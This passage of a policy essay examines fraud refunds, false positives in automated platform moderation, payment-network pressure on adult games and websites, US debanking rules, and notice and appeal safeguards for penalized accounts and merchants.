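There is little sign so far in Britain that the prospect of refunds has made people careless or led them to invent scams, as critics predicted it would. Banks rejected about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been careful enough, and 0.5% because the customer had lied. The real figures are probably higher, because banks told Frontier that carelessness is hard to prove, and a few suspected more false claims than they could prove.

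But the first year was a weak test of whether refunds make people careless, because only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025. The number of scam payments also rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in low-value scams such as fake sales. Carelessness would probably show up first in those scams, although Frontier also found signs that fraudsters were splitting one scam into several smaller payments. Repeating the consumer survey once most people know about refunds would be a much better test.

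A Polish woman entered her login details on a copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. Her bank refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent. On October 15, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in *Payment services* (2026) that a bank must refund an unauthorized payment at once, unless it suspects the customer of fraud and reports this to the authorities. After refunding the money, the bank may try to recover it by proving gross negligence. Banks will seldom find it worthwhile to pursue someone for €700, so even careless customers will probably keep refunds of small losses.

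### Do refunds make banks turn people away?

Meta waits until it is nearly certain before acting on suspects because victims bear the loss. By the same rule, a bank that pays refunds has reason to act on a slight suspicion, and so may become too cautious. Suppose a receiving bank would owe £500 if a £1,000 transfer turned out to be a scam, and stopping an honest transfer costs it £20 in staff time and annoyance. The bank then saves money on average by stopping any payment with more than about a 4% chance of fraud. At that threshold, up to 24 of every 25 customers it stops could be honest.

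Frontier found that payments had become more cumbersome mainly for transfers abroad, cryptocurrency purchases, suspected mules and possibly vulnerable customers. Some people it interviewed feared that firms would stop serving risky customers altogether. It found no clear evidence of this in the first year, though rising refund costs took 2.6% of one firm's revenue. Costs like that give a firm a strong reason to be more selective about its customers. The two FTC commissioners in the Nuvei case had the same concern when they rejected automatic liability for payment processors.

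If platforms had to refund victims and simply lowered their 95% threshold for banning advertisers, they would also ban more honest ones. They could instead ask suspected advertisers to prove their identity, or to prove that they are licensed if they sell investments, before showing their ads. Honest advertisers would then face some paperwork and a short wait, which is much less harmful than losing their accounts.

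## Who is harmed by mistake, and who may challenge the decision?

Mistakes mostly harm honest creators, small sellers and lawful businesses that some people find offensive. A creator can usually appeal to the platform and, in the EU, to an outside dispute body whose ruling the platform may ignore. A seller who loses card payments after pressure from a card network may never learn who made the decision.

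### How a 1% error rate adds up

Suppose a platform pays 100,000 accounts. Its detector flags 90% of deceivers and wrongly flags 1% of honest accounts. All the figures are invented.

| Deceivers among the 100,000 | Deceivers flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Honest share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 800 | 4% |
| 2,000 | 1,800 | 980 | 35% |
| 200 | 180 | 998 | 85% |

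The detector is equally good in every row, but as deceivers become rarer, honest accounts make up a larger share of the accounts it flags. A bank that screens new shops in a risky category will therefore make fewer mistakes per penalty than a platform that scans everyone with the same tool.

A second, unrelated test helps a lot. If it clears 90% of the honest accounts in the middle row and 10% of the deceivers, 98 honest accounts and 1,620 deceivers remain, and the honest share falls from 35% to 6%.

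The remaining mistakes cost much less if the platform holds the money instead of banning the account. Suppose an honest account earns $1,000 a month and the platform takes two months to correct an error. A ban costs the owner $2,000 in lost income. If the platform keeps running ads and sets the income aside, the owner receives the $2,000 after the correction. At the 2% a month that honest affiliates wanted for waiting in the earlier example, the delay costs at most $80. YouTube already does something similar in many copyright disputes, running ads and holding the revenue until the dispute ends.

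Holding the money works best for ad income and royalties. A shop that needs this week's sales to buy next week's stock may not survive a two-month hold. A hold also doesn't stop a channel of fabricated news from misleading people.

### Are fewer than 1% of terminations mistakes?

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse* (Liu, Orten and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's automated system removed 130,000 channels in six months, belonging to 50,000 clusters of related channels. Outlook Respawn notes that Google has not confirmed that the unnamed platform is YouTube, but it almost certainly is.

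The system looks for signs that one operator controls several accounts and for signs of mass-produced synthetic content. It acts where the two overlap. Mathur, Liu and colleagues write that channels with high-confidence scores skip human review, while a person reviews the ambiguous ones. They say the focus on coordinated groups protects individual creators who are experimenting with AI tools.

Google reversed fewer than 1% of the terminations, but the error rate could be higher, because some wrongly terminated owners don't appeal and others lose their appeals. If 5% of terminations are wrong, a fifth of the affected owners appeal and half of those appeals succeed, the platform reverses only 0.5% of its terminations, or a tenth of its mistakes. Louderback makes the same objection in *THE SLOP PURGE HAS ARRIVED.. Don't Get caught!* and adds that 1% would still be about 500 clusters.

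Mathur and colleagues also report that the content classifier's automatic penalties were 92% to 95% precise, so 5% to 8% were mistakes. If that held for all 130,000 channels, between 6,500 and 10,400 terminations would have been wrong, but fewer than 1,300 were reversed. The real number of mistakes is probably lower, because the classifier is only one of the two tests and people review the unclear cases.

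But the two tests are related for some businesses. Louderback points out that podcast networks, children's media companies and video translation firms often use shared templates, synchronized uploads and common infrastructure. An honest company of this kind could fail both tests for the same reason, so the second would do little to protect it.

### Creators without faces, and creators without income

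Some creators narrate their own videos but never appear on camera. In June 2026 Constantin reported that YouTube's campaign against AI slop was hurting these creators, even when their videos were made entirely by people, because YouTube's recommendations had begun to favor hosts who show their faces. YouTube has not published how many creators were affected or how much income they lost.

These creators are in a weak position to complain. If YouTube ends a channel's pay, the owner has a decision to appeal. But if its software recommends the channel less often, views and income fall, and the owner gets no notice and may not know why.

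Winning an appeal may not help much either. Fortune (2017) described a video maker named Taylor, with more than 750,000 followers, whose videos YouTube's systems kept marking as unsuitable for advertising. He appealed, and YouTube restored every clip but one. By then the videos had already drawn most of their viewers, since many videos get the bulk of their views in a day or two, and Taylor took a job driving a dump truck. If YouTube had shown ads and held the money during the appeals, he would have lost much less, though some advertisers would have paid to appear beside videos they might have objected to.

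Gamepressure's *YouTuber loses channel to AI error, wins legal battle* reports that the owner of a channel called Chase Car lost it despite a ruling in his favor. In 2024 YouTube's software stopped his pay for reusing other people's material, and a human reviewer restored it. That November YouTube terminated the channel for spam and deceptive practices and instantly rejected his appeal, so he went to ADROIT, a dispute body that handles such cases under EU law. ADROIT ruled in July 2025 that YouTube could not point to any violation, but YouTube did not act on the ruling. Such rulings are not binding under the EU's Digital Services Act.

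YouTube says a person reviews every appeal against a content decision. An instant rejection is hard to reconcile with that, unless YouTube treats channel terminations differently. Creator Handbook reports that owners of terminated channels get one appeal, which they must make within a year.

### Adult games on Steam and itch.io

On July 11, 2025, Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against pornography, urged PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and others to stop processing payments for gaming sites that hosted games about rape, incest and child abuse. 404 Media found that the group's claim of "hundreds" of such games rested on tags that users had added. Four days after the group's appeal, Steam, the largest online store for PC games, banned some kinds of adult content. 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games* reports that developers had to meet the standards of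 payment processors and financial institutions.

The smaller store itch.io hid every adult game from its search and browsing pages, without giving creators advance notice. It explained in *Update on NSFW content* (2025) that anyone could publish on the site, that it had more than two million product pages, and that it did not trust the tags to identify the games at issue. It also said it had "limited ability" to push back because it was small, and that losing PayPal would prevent it from paying many of its sellers.

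So a complaint about some games cut off the audience for all of them, much as a detector would if it flagged every honest account in its category. The company later restored free adult games to its listings while it looked for processors that would accept the paid ones, according to GamingOnLinux's *itch.io to reindex free adult content* (2025).

Developers also said itch.io had frozen payouts for games it removed, according to GamesMarket. The company replied that it had no interest in withholding anyone's earnings, and that it refused payouts to people who joined, openly broke its terms and made sales before being banned. It did not publish how many payouts it froze or later released. Payment companies don't seem to publish such figures either, so outsiders can't tell how often small sellers get their money back.

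It was hard to tell who had made the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had dealt with the processors and their banks, which then cited Mastercard's rule against sales that damage its brand. Each company could blame another, and developers had no contract with most of them.

Some removals under payment pressure are justified. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* contrasts the games with AI models on Civitai that people used to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Those models harmed identifiable people in a way that games about invented characters do not, and Mastercard's consent rules for adult sites address that harm.

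### Can payment firms act as censors?

In December 2010 Visa, Mastercard, PayPal, Western Union and Bank of America stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks, which had begun publishing secret US diplomatic cables. The donors had not been deceived, no court had found that WikiLeaks had broken the law, and the US Treasury said a month later that it lacked the evidence to sanction it. WikiLeaks said the blockade cost it 95% of its revenue.

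The successful challenge relied on contract law. DataCell, an Icelandic company that collected donations for WikiLeaks, sued Valitor, the local payment processor that had cut it off. In April 2013, Iceland's Supreme Court ordered Valitor to reopen the service or pay a daily fine. The challenge took more than two years and worked only because DataCell had a contract to enforce, which WikiLeaks did not have with Visa.

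The other leading case concerned Backpage, an American website for classified ads. In June 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of the county that includes Chicago, wrote to Visa and Mastercard demanding that they stop letting their cards pay for ads on the site, because some of the ads promoted prostitution. Both companies cut off the whole site within days. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, pointed out that adult ads were only one of the site's eleven types of ads. Dart had earlier sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost.

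Backpage sued Dart for violating its right to free speech. Dart argued that he was only expressing his opinion, and Visa denied feeling threatened, according to a case summary by the legal research site Midpage. The court ruled for Backpage that November and ordered Dart not to threaten or coerce payment companies into dropping it. One judge compared Dart's campaign to killing someone by "cutting off his oxygen supply," according to the digital rights group EFF. EFF had filed a brief calling payment systems a "natural choke point" for online speech.

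Later events complicate the use of the Backpage case as a warning. In 2018 federal authorities seized the site, and its chief executive pleaded guilty to conspiring to facilitate prostitution and launder money, including by hiding from card companies what the payments were for. The sheriff may have been right about much of the site's business, but the court objected to how he acted, since a threat to a card company gives the accused no hearing and removes lawful ads along with unlawful ones.

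The ruling restrains officials, not private companies, so if Visa had dropped Backpage or WikiLeaks purely on its own initiative, the First Amendment would have offered no remedy. In 2024, in a case about pressure on insurers and banks to drop the National Rifle Association, the US Supreme Court confirmed that officials may persuade such companies but not coerce them. The state attorneys general who asked payment companies in 2025 to stop serving deepfake tools attached no penalty to the request, so it was probably permitted.

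### Why fraud is different

Fraud is illegal whatever the fraudster's politics, so a payment company can refuse to handle it without judging anyone's opinions. Both the company and the merchant can check the evidence. An honest shop can produce the tracking number if an investigator's order never arrives, or show that it refunded the customers if two banks report it. Failing to act against fraud also harms its victims, who get no chance to appeal.

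This is a strong argument for controls on fake shops, cloned-voice scams and bot traffic. It gets weaker the less the deception resembles fraud. The 150 British channels that spread fake videos hostile to the Labour Party seem to have been after advertising income, but a platform that stopped paying them would still be accused of taking sides. No viewer paid for the videos, so the platform has to decide whether political claims are false, and it can easily get that wrong. X's rule on undisclosed AI war videos avoids some of this difficulty because it depends on how a video was made, not whether its message is true.

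### US rules against "debanking"

Since 2025, the US government has moved to stop financial companies from refusing customers over their politics, a practice critics call debanking. President Trump's executive order of August 7, 2025, covers refusals based on a customer's political or religious beliefs or lawful industry, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), and several other measures followed.

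In April 2026 two bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), barred themselves from criticizing a bank over "reputation risk." They also may not encourage a bank to close accounts because of a customer's views, protected speech, or lawful but politically disfavored business (OCC 2026). The Federal Reserve proposed a similar rule that February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor 2026). These rules bind regulators, so a bank may still close an account for its own reasons. They define reputation risk as harm to public perception that isn't clearly and directly related to a bank's finances or operations (Compliance Alliance, *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators*, 2026). Chargebacks from a fake shop cost the bank money, so they should fall outside this definition.

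On March 26, 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson warned PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard that refusing service over political or religious views might be an unfair or deceptive practice. The warning extended the campaign from banks to other payment firms, according to *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry* (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, 2026). In October the OCC reported that some of the largest US banks had let political concerns shape whom they served, according to *OCC Report Accuses Banking Giants of Political ‘Debanking’* (PYMNTS, 2026).

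None of this prevents action against fraud. The FTC (2026) letter to Visa cites the agency's cases against Paddle, a processor it accused of serving fraudulent merchants, and Restoro, a tech-support scam. A processor now faces legal risk whether it keeps a fraudster or drops a customer because of the customer's politics. The sensible response is to record the specific evidence of fraud before closing an account, which would also help honest merchants who want to appeal. A cautious firm might instead hesitate to act against a fake charity that presents itself as a political cause.

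The letters are narrower than the executive order, and would probably not have helped the developers on itch.io, whose games were sexual, not political or religious. It is also unclear whether they would help Wishtender, a lawful platform used by dominatrixes, which Stripe dropped. Stripe had added "fetish services" to its prohibited businesses in January 2024. 404 Media thought this could explain the decision, but the announcement did not say which policy had changed.

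### Advertiser boycotts

US policy on boycotts affects the exclusion lists that advertisers use to avoid content farms. In 2025 the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic on condition that it not steer advertising away from publishers over political or ideological views. An individual advertiser can still choose where its own ads appear.

Excluding a site because it shows 40 ads per visitor, or because its readers are bots, has nothing to do with ideology. The condition is more likely to affect lists based on whether a site's news is reliable, because it also restricts Omnicom's use of outside ratings of accuracy and journalistic standards. NewsGuard, whose counts of AI-written news sites depend on such judgments, sued the FTC in February 2026. The condition may therefore make it harder for a large agency to avoid AI-written news sites, even apolitical ones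 that exist only to collect ad money. Advertisers could rely more on measures that don't involve judging the news, such as the number of ads per page or articles published per day.

### Notice, reasons and appeals

Digital rights groups and academics set out the usual proposals in the Santa Clara Principles of 2018. The principles call for platforms to publish how much they remove, tell each affected user the reason, and offer a timely appeal, reviewed by someone who took no part in the first decision. Companies and governments have adopted parts of these proposals.

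| Safeguard | Who has adopted it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | British banks, which must generally give 90 days before closing accounts opened since April 28, 2026 | Exceptions where a bank suspects serious crime |
| Reasons | Platforms in the EU, by law, including when they stop payments; British banks under the same 2026 rules | Doesn't cover a card network's pressure on a processor |
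| Deadline | British banks that delay a transfer (four business days); YouTube when it holds payments (90 days) | A ban can last indefinitely |
| Appeal | YouTube, once per terminated channel | Instant rejections |
| Outside review | Dispute bodies in the EU | Rulings don't bind the platform |
| Published error rates | Platforms in the EU, which must report the possible error rate of automated moderation | Platforms measure their own errors |

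EU law requires platforms to file their explanations for restrictions in a public database. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) reports that the database held 153 million statements labeled "Synthetic Media" from September 2023 to April 2026, or about 160,000 a day. Most reported reduced visibility, and platforms usually acted on their own initiative rather than on a complaint. But the statements don't establish that a platform restricted anything because it was synthetic, and they include no independent check on whether the decision was right.

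Ninety days' notice would also give a scammer time to empty the account, which could take only an hour. For suspected fraud, it makes more sense for the company to freeze the money and explain why immediately, then release the money automatically if it hasn't made its case by a fixed date. With a deadline, a slow investigation counts against the company, which controls how fast it moves.

Platforms could have outside reviewers examine a random sample of penalized accounts, including those whose owners never appealed, to estimate how many were penalized by mistake. If reviewers found 50 errors in a sample of 1,000 terminated channels, the true error rate would probably be between about 4% and 6.5%. At half an hour per channel, the review would take only 500 hours.
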